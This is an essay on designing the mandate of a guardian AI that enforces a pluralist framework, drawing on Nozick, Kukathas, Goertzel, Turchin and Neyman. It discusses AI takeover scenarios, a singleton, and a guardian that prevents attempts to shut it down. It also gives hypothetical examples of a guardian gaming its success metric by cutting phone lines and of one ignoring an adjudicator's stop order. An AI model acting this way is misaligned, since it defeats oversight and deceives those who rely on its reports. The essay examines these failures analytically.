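# Mandate and limits of an AI that enforces a pluralist framework

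## What a pluralist framework is and why someone must enforce it

A pluralist framework is a small set of common rules under which communities with different values govern themselves. A monastery, a farming commune, a strict religious town and a city of libertines can live under the same framework without having to approve of one another. One common rule is a harm floor, a minimum standard of treatment that no community may let anyone fall below, whatever its own rules say. Another is an exit right, a person's enforceable right to leave a community. Each community settles most other things for itself, including property, marriage, worship and who governs.

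The idea comes from political philosophers who had human governments in mind. More recently, several writers have proposed that a guardian AI enforce the framework, with the force and authority to uphold it against any community that breaks it. The guardian's mandate is the written statement of what it may do, to whom, on what evidence and for how long. Anyone who drafts such a mandate faces questions that the philosophers raised decades ago and mostly left open.

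### Nozick's framework for utopia

The best-known version comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) reaches it through a thought experiment. You imagine the world you would most like to live in and fill it with people. Each of them may stay or leave for a world of their own imagining, whose inhabitants may do the same. Nozick calls a world with this freedom an association, and a world that stops some of its inhabitants from emigrating an "east-berlin". He then asks which associations would last, meaning that no member can imagine another lasting association they would rather join.

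A tyranny would not last, because if you exploit everyone else in your world, they would be better off in a copy of it without you and would leave for the copy. More generally, Nozick says that a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off in an association of their own. He relates this to what economists call the core of a game, the set of allocations that no coalition can improve on for all its members by breaking away. He also argues informally that, because any number of rival associations can bid for a newcomer, each person ends up with what her presence is worth to the others, unless everyone in the association accepts some other principle of sharing.

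Nozick's model has no police and no judge. Only the ability to leave protects people from exploitation, because an exploiter runs out of people to exploit. But this does not guarantee a minimum standard of protection from harm. Nozick concedes that the principle a world's inhabitants unanimously favour "might be quite atrocious", and nothing in the model forbids it. He also concedes that he has not shown that stable associations must exist.

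The model's real-world counterpart is a wide range of communities that people can enter if the community admits them, leave if they wish, and reshape. Nozick calls this the framework, and under it "no one can impose his own utopian vision upon others". His case for it starts from how different people are. He lists some forty names, among them Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Casey Stengel and Emma Goldman, and asks whether a single kind of life could be best for all of them. Even people who want the same goods will trade them off differently. And even if one kind of society were best for everybody, Nozick thinks that nobody could work out its design by thought alone. People would have to find it by trying communities out and abandoning the bad ones, which the framework lets them do.

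A liberal framework can contain very illiberal communities. Nozick allows them to restrict the books that circulate, regulate sexual behaviour and interfere with members for their own good. A commune may insist on equal sharing and refuse to let a member opt out while she stays, even if an exemption would be easy to arrange. He has some reservations about this. He observes that "Don't join" is a fair answer to someone considering a community, but a much weaker one to someone who has built a life there and seen the rules change. As a remedy, he says members can write into their terms of entry that the community will compensate them if it departs from an agreed structure, and they can use the money to leave.

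Nozick lists the ways in which actual life falls short of the model. The neighbours you would have chosen may not exist. Communities come into conflict and need some way to settle disputes. Finding out about other communities and moving to them take effort and money. Some communities may also keep their members ignorant of the alternatives to stop them from leaving, and then somebody has to enforce freedom of movement against people who want to restrict it.

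The framework therefore needs a central authority. Nozick gives this role to the minimal state, which, as Bader's *The framework for utopia* explains, he defended earlier in his book. Its main job would be to stop communities from invading and seizing one another. It would also adjudicate conflicts that they could not settle peacefully and enforce the individual's right to leave. The main problem for someone drafting a mandate is how to make sure that the authority does these things and nothing else. Nozick calls this problem difficult and important but sets it aside because he has "nothing special to add" to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances.

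### Kukathas's archipelago

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas proposed a framework with much less central authority. In *The liberal archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) treats freedom of association as the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that liberal society is the sea in this metaphor and associations are the islands. Each association's members set its rules and may enforce them on one another, and those who will not comply leave or face exclusion. The society counts as liberal because people can move between associations and found new ones, however illiberal a given association may be. Norton adds that freedom of association has value even for people with no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs, whether or not they chose those beliefs.

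So far this picture is close to Nozick's, but Kukathas differs on what stands above the communities. He describes a free society as competing and overlapping jurisdictions rather than a hierarchy of authorities. He is not quite an anarchist. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) quotes him admitting that his sympathies with some forms of anarchism are evident, but notes that he does not rule out every role for the state.

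A central authority with very little power is attractive because there is little for anyone to capture or abuse, but it leaves people who cannot leave their community unaided without help. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of strongly protecting freedom of conscience, but argue that his theory, which relies on freedom of association and exit, does not protect it adequately. Their objection is strongest where a community controls its members' means of leaving. Nozick's scheme and Kukathas's are largely equivalent for someone with savings and a relative in another community, but they differ greatly for someone who is locked in, because only Nozick's gives her an authority to call on.

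### A member who wants to leave

Take a woman named Ruth, who joined a closed community at eighteen and is now thirty-four. The elders keep everyone's identity papers in a safe. Her earnings have gone into a common fund since she joined. Her two children sleep in the community's dormitory and attend its school. She wants to leave and take them with her.

Nothing so far necessarily violates the harm floor. Ruth is tired of the ban on outside books and of asking permission to travel to the next town, but a pluralist framework can allow rules like these. Suppose she tells the elders she plans to leave, and they lock her in a storeroom and stop feeding her. This violates any plausible version of the harm floor, and would do so even if Ruth had never thought of leaving. The harm floor protects her for as long as she lives in the community. The exit right protects her ability to leave, and the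 elders can violate it without touching her, by keeping the safe shut.

For her right to be more than words on paper, some enforcer must be able to do four things:

1. Learn of the case. Either Ruth can get a message out through a channel that the elders cannot close, or the enforcer has some means of looking in. Nozick's worry about ignorance applies here too, since a member who has never heard of the exit right will not invoke it.
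2. Reach her. The enforcer has to get past the gate and speak to her alone, because with the elders in the room it cannot distinguish a free answer from a frightened one.
3. Overcome resistance. If the community bars the road, the enforcer must win, and must be so likely to win that most communities never try. It must also open the safe or issue new papers.
4. Bring her somewhere that admits her.

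The last item is easy to forget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* discusses the right to exit separately from the right to exclude and the right to organizational autonomy, and Ruth's case shows why the separation matters. Her own community claims autonomy, and every other community may use its right to exclude her. She would then have the right to leave but nowhere to go. Slate Star Codex's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a blog essay that describes a similar scheme, solves this problem with a capital city that accepts anyone.

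Force does not settle what happens to Ruth's money or her children. Nozick asks what someone who leaves a community may take with her, and what follows if the community educated her on the explicit understanding that she would use her skills there. Ruth agreed to pool her earnings, and the elders will cite that agreement. About children, Nozick says only that someone must ensure they learn of the range of alternatives in the world, though he admits that their home community might think it important to keep some of these from them. That leaves open who Ruth's children should live with. Questions like these need an adjudicator, the body that decides whether somebody broke a rule and whether the guardian acted within its mandate.

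Ruth may also have signed away her right to exit when she joined. Nozick believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, though he noted that other writers disagree. On his view, a promise never to leave would seem to bind her too. A mandate has to specify whether such promises are binding. If they are, any community can require one as a condition of entry, and the right to exit then protects only members of communities that didn't.

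### Strong enough to rule them all

To help one woman leave a closed community, the enforcer has needed a source of information inside it, a power of entry, superior force, transport, control over identity papers and the authority to rule on property and custody. It needs all of this for every community, because it cannot know in advance which ones will stop their members from leaving. But an enforcer with enough power to overrule any community could also rule all of them.

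That does not strictly follow, because a force that can beat each community singly might still lose to all of them together. In practice, though, it can fight them one at a time, and each has reason to hope that it will not be next, particularly when the first target is a community that everybody dislikes. An enforcer that succeeded would come close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

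Economists who study property know the same problem. A government can use the courts and police that protect your property to take it from you. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) therefore argues that thriving markets need both a well-designed economic system and a political foundation that limits the state's ability to confiscate wealth. In *Federalism, Chinese Style* (1994), Weingast, Qian and Montinola describe the dilemma as one of commitment, in which a government must be strong enough both to enforce the rules and to bind itself credibly to honouring them. Their epigraph quotes the economist Douglass North: "how does one get the state to behave like an impartial third party?"

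People who expect the government to seize their gains, whether outright, through onerous taxes or by printing money, invest and work less even before anything is taken. Communities under an unbound guardian would presumably react in a similar way, by hiding their affairs from it, arming themselves or refusing to join the framework. A guardian that never abused its power could therefore still wreck the framework if nobody had reason to believe that it never would.

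Weingast and colleagues doubt that a good reputation is enough to solve this. They look to institutions that create a balance of power, and their case is China, whose economy had grown by about nine percent a year for fifteen years without democracy, secure private property or independent courts. They attribute this growth to the central government having handed primary control of local economies to local governments, in ways that it would find difficult, though not impossible, to reverse. Their explanation covers one country and was made after the fact, and they warn that the decentralization still lacked the institutions to make it stable in the long run. It also depends on local governments having some power of their own to resist the central government. Communities under a guardian AI may have very little, since the scheme calls for a guardian that none of them can resist.

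### What an AI enforcer is made of

While a government's conduct depends on officials, laws and rival institutions, much of what a guardian AI does would depend on its training and instructions.

Developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line. They run a very large mathematical model through vast quantities of examples and graded attempts, adjusting its internal numbers until its output comes closer to what they want. They can test the resulting tendencies but cannot reliably identify them by inspecting those numbers.

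Instructions are text, usually in ordinary language, that tells the trained system what its operator wants it to do and what it must not do. They steer the system without changing its internal numbers. How faithfully it follows them, especially in situations their author did not foresee, depends on its training.

Alignment means that an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it intend. Suppose the drafters want a world in which people like Ruth can leave, and they measure success by the number of unresolved complaints. A guardian that brought that number to zero by cutting the phone lines would be badly misaligned.

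Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, suspension and shutdown by those entitled to order it. An AI can be aligned without being corrigible. Suppose the guardian is at Ruth's gate when the adjudicator orders it to stop, because new evidence suggests that one of the children is not hers. A corrigible guardian stops, even if it is confident that the evidence is forged. A guardian that cared about Ruth's exit right but lacked corrigibility might go in anyway. If it were right about the forgery, Ruth would get home with both children, but every community watching would learn that the guardian follows the adjudicator's orders only when it agrees with them.

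## Deciding whether the enforcer should be a single AI

Nothing in Ruth's case requires a single AI. Human police could open the safe, and several enforcers could divide the work and watch one another. Most people who proposed a single guardian AI feared that new technology would let a small group, or a badly designed machine, destroy civilization, and they wanted something strong enough to stop it. They wrote little about people who want to leave their communities, so a drafter who borrows from them has to check which parts of their designs would help someone like Ruth.

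### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a guardian AI that would keep the world under control for a limited time. He expected a Singularity, the point at which AI systems improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict what follows, but thought nobody knew how to make it go well. His "AI Nanny" would delay the Singularity while people worked that out. He chose the name because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then goes away.

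The Nanny would be more intelligent than people, though "not too dramatically so". Goertzel suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, which is a large gap if humans are to supervise it. It would use surveillance systems worldwide, control a vast number of robots, and connect to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation. It would choose the actions it calculated would best achieve an explicit set of goals.

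Some of these goals would have the Nanny help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food and housing, and stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its ability to do its job. Other goals would restrain it, with strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also have to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it had misread its goals.

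Within 200 years, a number that Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary, the Nanny would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI. He names no human body that would take power back. If the hard problems were still unsolved by then, he says, people might launch the Nanny again. His follow-up paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a version designed to prevent the Singularity forever. In the 2011 essay, he replies only "Oops" to an imagined case in which someone discovers a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake.

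Goertzel's argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can practically halt the advance of technology.
2. As it advances, people can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans become less and less able to monitor what others are developing and to head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
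5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

He concludes that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea, although he finds it odious in the same way as government.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a more ambitious AI safe. If they are right, anyone able to build the Nanny would be close to able to build the more ambitious AI it is meant to wait for. Goertzel answers a similar complaint by arguing that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals stable while it radically rewrites itself, which the Nanny is designed not to do. Avoiding that problem does make the task easier, but a system that runs the world's robots needs the right goals on its first day, whether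 or not it ever rewrites itself.

The Nanny would also be a poor guardian for a pluralist framework. Its mandate to abolish disease and scarcity gives it a reason to interfere with a sect that refuses medicine or a monastery that has chosen poverty. Its inhibition against doing what a strong majority opposes would not protect unpopular minorities. Most people might welcome the Nanny breaking up Ruth's community over its ban on outside books, even though the framework allows the ban.

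### Turchin's AI police

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Alexey Turchin assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe. A Nanny as clever as Goertzel's would raise the same problem of control, so he looks for one made of narrow AI. Such systems outperform people at particular tasks, such as breaking codes or finding patterns in huge datasets, but lack general intelligence.

The plan has four steps. First, a group gains a decisive advantage over everyone else through narrow AI, and knows it. Second, it uses the advantage to take over the world. Third, it sets up a global surveillance system, the "AI police", to control nuclear weapons, biological risks and unauthorized AI research. Fourth, it bans advanced AI research or lets it proceed slowly along some safe path. Turchin thinks the group would most likely be an intelligence service of a nuclear superpower. As an example of an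 advantage that its holders could recognise, he gives the machine that Alan Turing built to break the German Enigma cipher. The Axis powers would have switched to harder codes if they had had similar machines. Because they didn't switch, the Allies could infer that the Allied side was ahead.

Turchin does not recommend this plan, which he presents as the logical course for a hypothetical "rational" agent. He calls it potentially dangerous and immoral because it amounts to starting a war against the whole world without an overwhelming advantage. He would much prefer countries to form a United Nations committee to prevent global risks, though he thinks this committee would also need AI police.

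Narrow AI is easier to control, but using it leaves its owners in charge of the world. Turchin expects them to pursue nationalistic or sectarian goals more often than safety, and he worries about a government captured by people seeking private profit. He notes that an overcentralized system often has a blind spot at its own centre. A mandate for AI police would therefore have to bind the agency that runs them, even though that agency would control the evidence of whether it was complying.

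### Neyman's night watchman

Eric Neyman's July 2025 blog post, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, comes closest to Nozick, whose minimal state is also called a night-watchman state. Neyman, who works on AI alignment, wanted an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would play an equivalent role by keeping the peace between countries. He assumes that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, that AI will go from helping people with important decisions to surpassing people within a year or two, and that researchers have more or less solved alignment. The night-watchman ASI could then be the centrepiece of a treaty between the two countries.

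It would have these duties:

- Keep the peace. The guardian prevents invasions and catastrophes such as genocide and bioterrorism, and leaves one-off murders and other small crimes to national governments.
- Observe the world in enough detail to do this, with as little intrusion as possible.
- Prevent competing superintelligences, either by blocking the training runs that might create them or by auditing the results. The guardian keeps improving itself so that it can safely allow other AIs to become more capable.
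- Prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures that its founders agreed on.
- Prevent premature claims to space.
- Prevent other kinds of lock-in, meaning arrangements that later generations cannot undo, such as an authoritarian government that uses AI to entrench itself.
- Prevent underhanded negotiation tactics, such as extortion.

Neyman expects the guardian to use little force. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the guardian would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the guardian would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. He explains the duty about space by imagining that England, in 1700, had given the other major powers all of Canada in exchange for the rest of the Milky Way. We would not honour that treaty today, because its signatories did not represent us and did not know how much they were giving up.

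This guardian would do almost nothing for Ruth. It polices relations between states, so it would not act against her elders. To serve a pluralist framework, it would also have to enforce the exit right and the harm floor for individuals. Those duties would change its character, because it could not detect a woman locked in a storeroom by satellite, as it could an army massing on a border.

### What Neyman's readers objected to

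One reader complained that the post "smuggles in" duties that go well beyond a night watchman's. The reader argued that most negotiation involves leverage, and that few countries would let an AI decide which kinds are underhanded. That seems right, since a guardian that may strike down unfair bargains would have grounds to examine nearly every agreement. The reader also called the duty about space unnecessary, because later powers would simply ignore an absurd claim, much as most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided up newly discovered lands. This is less convincing, because other countries could ignore that treaty by using their own ships, whereas a claimant whose machines had already settled a region of space might be able to hold it.

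The duty to keep the peace is also ambiguous. Another reader asked what the guardian would do if China sent police to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a state began a genocide against a regional group and the group tried to secede. The guardian would have to decide whether other countries may step in. In a civil war, both sides may claim to be the government, and the guardian would have to decide whether each side's foreign allies are invaders or were invited.

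Neyman answers some of this, though he gives no rule for secession. His list includes preventing genocide. The major powers would settle foreseeable disputes before building the guardian, and he accepts with regret that they might have to exempt a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China to sign. For unforeseen disputes, a panel of people or AIs could interpret the rules as courts do. Alternatively, the guardian could simulate such a panel or work out a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their power.

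He cites the American Constitution to show that compromise is possible. Its drafters disagreed about the slave trade but reached a deal because every state gained from union. But that deal protected the slave trade for twenty years, and enslaved people had no part in making it. The Taiwanese might be in a similar position. In a pluralist framework, the harm floor is an obvious concession for powerful communities to make, since their leaders are not the ones who would fall below it. A bargain that gives each party influence in proportion to its power would also be a strange way to interpret rules meant to protect weak communities from strong ones.

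Another reader observed that banning war changes every later negotiation. What you can get in a negotiation depends on what happens if the talks fail, and between countries the last resort has been war. Suppose one community dams a river and another downstream runs short of water. Without a guardian, the upstream community has some reason to share, because its neighbours might attack the dam. A guardian that forbids force removes that reason, so the upstream community can refuse for ever. The guardian has taken no side, but its ban keeps the existing distribution of water in place whenever the two communities fail to agree.

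The same reader thought existing property rights, without war, were a reasonable fallback on Earth, but saw no equivalent for resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space. Neyman wants to leave such questions to people who will be wiser and have better advisers, and his ban on premature claims would give them time. The reader worries that the powers may not be able to wait, since each will want to know its fallback before it agrees to the guardian. A pluralist framework's mandate therefore needs a rule for disputes that communities fail to settle, because the guardian's existence will impose one anyway.

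One commenter questioned whether an AI was needed. They argued that countries could already make very strong commitments by threatening to attack anyone who broke them, and that countries mostly lack commitments because they do not know what they want to commit to. Powerful countries have also rarely deferred to impartial judges, although they could have found some. The commenter conceded that an enforcer that never used its surveillance for any other purpose might be a big improvement.

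### Treaties and inspections

A more conventional option is a treaty between communities, with inspectors to check that they keep it. Neyman himself suggests this for a world where AI improves gradually and people do not fully trust it to be aligned. The major powers would build stronger systems step by step, and each would verify how the others trained theirs.

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) considers an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety rules for its members and inspects their facilities. When inspections fail, other countries have to resort to sanctions, as against Iran and North Korea, or to military force, as in Iraq. According to the paper, an agency for AI would have to act faster and hold tighter control, and would be "functionally equivalent to a world government".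 So a treaty that avoids relying on a single AI may still create a single enforcer.

Inspection works best on things that are few and hard to hide. Turchin and colleagues, for example, counted around 200 computer chip factories worldwide. A treaty could plausibly enforce a rule against building rival guardians or massing troops. It could do less to stop someone from making a pathogen in a small laboratory. Inspectors with a right to visit could learn of Ruth's case and might speak to her alone, but if the elders barred the gate, the inspectors could only write a report.

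### Communities that police one another

Communities could also enforce the framework themselves by punishing any member that breaks it. One version of this has been proposed for states. Under Mutually Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country that tries to build a destabilizing superintelligence can expect its rivals to retaliate. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* urges the United States to make this threat credible by expanding its capacity for cyberattacks and its surveillance of rival projects. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the idea interesting but warns that it depends on various assumptions.

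Turchin and colleagues describe a more elaborate arrangement, in which many AIs with different goals jointly restrain any that tries to take over. All the AIs must gain from cooperating and have a peaceful way to settle disputes. If the arrangement worked, no mistake in one system's goals would be fatal, and the group's combined intelligence would exceed that of any rogue member, at least for a while. They leave open whether the group would be stable or would collapse into war or rule by a single AI. They also note that one AI could do irreparable local damage, for example by building an enormous bomb, before the others reacted.

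Mutual policing suits rules that every community wants the others to keep. For example, every community fears invasion, so each has a reason to help punish an invader. Mutual policing suits the exit right less well, because a community that rescued Ruth would spend money and perhaps lose lives to help a stranger. Communities that want to keep their own members may even help one another do so. The American states did this in the Constitution, which Neyman cites as a model of compromise, when they agreed to return people who had escaped from slavery in another state.

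One of Neyman's readers suggested a variation with separate guardians in separate jurisdictions and free movement between them, so that people could choose the guardian that suited them. This would put some pressure on a bad guardian. But it depends on free movement, which a guardian that was losing people could end by closing its borders.

### Defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. He calls this d/acc, for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for "decentralized", among other things. Air filtering and faster vaccines would make engineered diseases less dangerous, and more secure software would do the same for cyberattacks. People who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful guardian. The reader of Neyman's post who proposed separate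 jurisdictions preferred this kind of future to a single guardian, because they thought a global monopoly on violence comes "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism".

Defensive technology could do much to keep communities from attacking each other, and it would not require an enforcer that anyone could capture. It could also help Ruth. If she could hide an encrypted phone, she could exchange messages that the elders could not read.

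But defensive technology that keeps out conquerors also keeps out rescuers, so it would protect a community's elders even as they broke the harm floor. Such technology supports the exit right only where it strengthens individuals against their own community, as encryption does. The approach would do little for a child in the dormitory who has never heard that there is anywhere else to live.

### Ordinary liberal institutions

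In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib doubt that the future needs radically new institutions. They argue that markets and democratic government, suitably updated, remain the best way to manage it, even with advanced AI and space colonies. They do not discuss a guardian AI as such, but the civilization they imagine looks a good deal like a pluralist framework. Some planets largely govern themselves under a hierarchy of federations, whose rules become less demanding as the territory they cover gets larger.

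Two of their arguments bear on who should enforce such rules. The first concerns commitment, the problem Weingast and colleagues found in governments. Goldstein and Salib draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite faces a possible revolt by the poor. The elite would like to promise higher taxes on itself, but the poor know it can break the promise once the danger passes, so they revolt anyway. Giving the poor the vote solves this, because the elite cannot easily take it away again. Communities under a guardian AI are like the poor before they could vote, except that they have no realistic prospect of revolt.

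The other argument is that democracy corrects errors. Voters can remove the people in charge when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter more in future, when policy will be more uncertain and bad rulers may live much longer. Goertzel's Nanny has no comparable mechanism, which is why he had so little to say about a fatal flaw.

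Goldstein and Salib are also sceptical that a single dominant power would emerge from a liberal society. An earlier paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, *AGI and Lock-In*, imagines most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up an institution with detailed goals and the means to defend itself. Goldstein and Salib ask why those powers would agree, when democratic systems promise their participants that nobody will consolidate power permanently. Neyman would answer that the major powers may fear war, or each other's superintelligence, more than they fear permanent consolidation. Goertzel thinks that cheap, destructive weapons make an AI Nanny necessary, whereas Goldstein and Salib suggest that such weapons would give rulers more to fear from their citizens, and so make democracy's ability to keep promises more valuable.

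In a functioning liberal state, existing institutions can enforce every rule of the framework. If Ruth lives in one, locking her up is already a crime, and a court can order the elders to release her and can decide who her children should live with. But no election or court has comparable authority over a sovereign community, or over a government that imprisons its own citizens. Majorities can also fail, by ignoring a closed community that harms its members or by persecuting one that doesn't.

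Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that AI could break democracy unless the rules change. AIs are cheap to copy, so if each had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could buy the election. They suggest capping AIs' total share of the vote or restricting how AIs reproduce, and writing these limits into a constitution. The reforms would have to be in place before AIs had enough votes to block them.

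### When a single AI enforcer is worth considering

The alternatives to a single guardian AI are strongest at preventing invasions and weakest at getting one person out of a sovereign community that wants to keep her. They may also fail against weapons that almost anybody can make, because there is too little to inspect and nobody to deter. A single guardian AI is worth considering for jobs like these where no court or police force can do them. That is not a reason to also give it the jobs that treaties or courts already do adequately.

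The case also depends heavily on whether the guardian would work. Goldstein and Salib give an example with invented numbers. A small group with good values seizes power and has a 20 percent chance of producing a future worth half as much as the best possible one. Liberal institutions are certain to produce a future worth 45 percent as much. The group's success would be worth slightly more, but the expected value of its plan is only 10 percent of the best possible future. This assumes that failure is worth nothing, and a guardian that turned on the communities could be worse than that.

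People living under the guardian would therefore need good evidence about what it has been trained to do. Neyman wants the major powers to agree on its duties and then be able to check that nobody has installed a backdoor. He thinks they can realistically hope for something about half as good, in which they mostly trust the process. If they cannot get even that, he advises considering something else, such as a conventional treaty.

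They would also have to agree to it before anyone switched it on. Turchin and colleagues warn that a country that tried to build an AI to suppress all the others might provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike, so a guardian that one side imposed could cause the war it was supposed to prevent. The consent of the great powers may be enough to avoid that, but a pluralist framework also needs the consent of its smaller communities, which would be harmed by any exemptions that the great powers wrote for themselves.

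Finally, there has to be a way to undo the decision. Neyman would let people amend the guardian's duties or retire it, but only with a consensus of the major powers. He requires consensus to keep the guardian stable, but a single major power that benefited from a bad guardian could then keep it in place.

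## Justifying a monopoly of force

Suppose the guardian arrives at Ruth's gate and the elders ask what gives it the right to come in. Its greater strength is not an answer, and neither is the world's need for protection from engineered plagues. Besides a right of entry, the guardian claims a monopoly of force, meaning that it decides who else may use force, and when, and punishes anyone who does so without its permission. The elders may not keep an armed guard or hire a rival protector, and neither may communities that have never harmed anyone.

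Nozick spends Part I of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* trying to justify a monopoly like this without assuming that anybody had agreed to it.

### From private protection to a minimal state

Nozick begins with people who have no government. Each has rights against violence, theft and fraud, and may defend herself, punish people who wrong her and make them pay compensation. This works badly because people exaggerate their own injuries and punish too harshly, which leads to feuds. The weak, meanwhile, cannot punish anybody. So people form groups whose members answer one another's calls for help. But nobody wants to be always on call, especially for the more paranoid members, so entrepreneurs begin to sell protection instead. Their agencies adopt procedures for deciding who is right, since few customers want an agency that sides with whoever complains first.

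Sooner or later, two protection agencies disagree about a dispute between their clients. If one always wins the resulting battles, clients leave the loser for the winner. If each wins close to its own headquarters, people move or switch agencies until a border separates the two agencies' clients. If they are evenly matched, they tire of fighting and set up a court to settle their disagreements. In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system that judges disputes and enforces rights. Nozick thinks protection tends towards monopoly because its value, unlike a car's, depends on how strong other people's protectors are, since a weaker agency can't protect its clients against a stronger one.

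Nozick calls this an invisible-hand explanation because nobody in the story was trying to create a state. The dominant agency is not quite a state yet, since it protects only its paying clients and has not claimed a monopoly on force. It cannot simply declare one, because it has only the rights that its clients transferred to it. When people combine, Nozick says, "No new rights and powers arise."

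The remaining obstacle is the person Nozick calls an independent, who lives among an agency's clients but refuses to join and enforces his own rights. Suppose a farmer decides that one of the agency's clients stole his horse, and sets out to flog him. If the client is guilty, the farmer has a right to punish him. But the agency doesn't know whether the client is guilty, and the farmer may have decided by reading tea leaves.

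Nozick deals with the farmer through procedural rights, which concern how others establish your guilt and which you hold even if you are guilty. You may resist anyone who tries to punish you by a procedure that is unreliable or unfair, or that nobody has shown to be reliable and fair. He supports this with the principle that if an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition held, you may not do it until you have put yourself in the best feasible position to check the condition and found that it holds. Flogging a man violates his rights unless he is guilty, so the farmer acts wrongly if he relies on tea leaves, even if the man is guilty.

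The clients transfer their right of resistance to the agency, which can then forbid the farmer's procedure and punish him for using it on them. In principle, the farmer has the same right to resist the agency's procedures if he finds them unreliable, but only the agency is strong enough to enforce its judgement everywhere. Nozick calls its monopoly de facto because it rests on this strength and not on a special right.

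The ban leaves the farmer unable to enforce his rights against the clients. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who make themselves safer by forbidding an action that only might harm others must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. His example is an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. This person might have driven all his life without hurting anybody, and losing his licence is a serious handicap in a society built around cars. The people who are safer with him off the road should therefore make up the cost of taxis or a chauffeur.

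The principle requires compensation only for people a ban disadvantages, meaning those it leaves badly placed compared with the normal situation, not merely worse off than they would otherwise have been. A manufacturer forbidden to use a dangerous process gets nothing if he has other profitable ones. A person under a ban also cannot charge whatever his neighbours would pay him to stop, because paying him not to endanger them leaves them no better off than if he did not exist. Nozick adds that people will not impose a ban if they value the extra safety less than the compensation they would owe those it disadvantages. He says he is "not completely comfortable" using a principle whose details he has not worked out.

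The cheapest way to compensate the farmer is usually to protect him against the agency's own clients. Nozick calls the agency an ultraminimal state while it has a monopoly but protects only people who pay. It becomes a minimal state when it also protects independents like the farmer. Nozick thinks its operators have a duty to take this step, because it would be wrong to keep the monopoly without compensating the people it disadvantages.

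### A guardian that somebody built

People would deliberately design a guardian AI, train it and give it weapons. Its builders therefore cannot appeal to a history in which a monopoly of force emerged from a market without anyone setting out to rule, and they have to defend each step as a deliberate act. Nozick's dominant agency won its position by attracting customers, but a guardian that started out with overwhelming strength might have none.

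The founders can transfer only the rights they have. Those rights cover much of Ruth's case, because in Nozick's state of nature anybody may help a victim who calls for help. If Ruth gets a message out of the storeroom, the guardian may break in on her behalf, without a monopoly and without the elders' agreement. Nozick also thinks that if somebody refuses to hand over what he owes you, you may trespass on his land and open his wallet to get it. By the same reasoning, the guardian may open the safe and take out Ruth's papers. But the village down the road may do the same, so the guardian needs a further argument to justify forbidding the village from trying.

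### When a community's justice is too risky

For Nozick, that further argument would be about reliability, and an AI might be very reliable. Suppose the village's rescue parties break into the wrong house one time in twenty, and the guardian does so one time in ten thousand. Nozick's agency had to rely on its own opinion of the farmer's tea-leaf reading, whereas the guardian would have error rates to compare.

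These figures would be hard to obtain. To measure how often a court convicts innocent people, you need a better way of knowing who was innocent than the trial itself. Testers could stage cases where they already knew the answer, but a guardian that did well on these might do worse against people who were really trying to deceive it.

The guardian might also fail Nozick's test. Nozick's agency may forbid a procedure merely because nobody knows it to be safe, and the communities could object to the guardian's procedures on the same ground. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, calls the most powerful AI systems deeply inscrutable and finds it hard to see how they could meet even a publicity requirement, that people be able to know how others exercise power over them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary if the system cannot justify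 them in terms people can understand. If the elders hear only that the guardian is right 9,999 times out of 10,000, they cannot tell whether their case is the one it got wrong. They would have the same right as Nozick's farmer to resist its procedures but, like him, little chance of success.

Reliability could also justify too large a monopoly. Nozick describes a risky procedure as one more likely than another to punish the innocent or to overpunish the guilty. If courts are judged against the best procedure available, every human court becomes unacceptable once the guardian is more reliable, and each improvement in the guardian strengthens its case for closing them. A mandate needs a fixed standard that a competent human court can meet. Nozick offers little help in choosing one, since he concedes that the natural-rights tradition, which counts even the theft of a penny as a violation, has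 no principled way to say how small a risk is acceptable.

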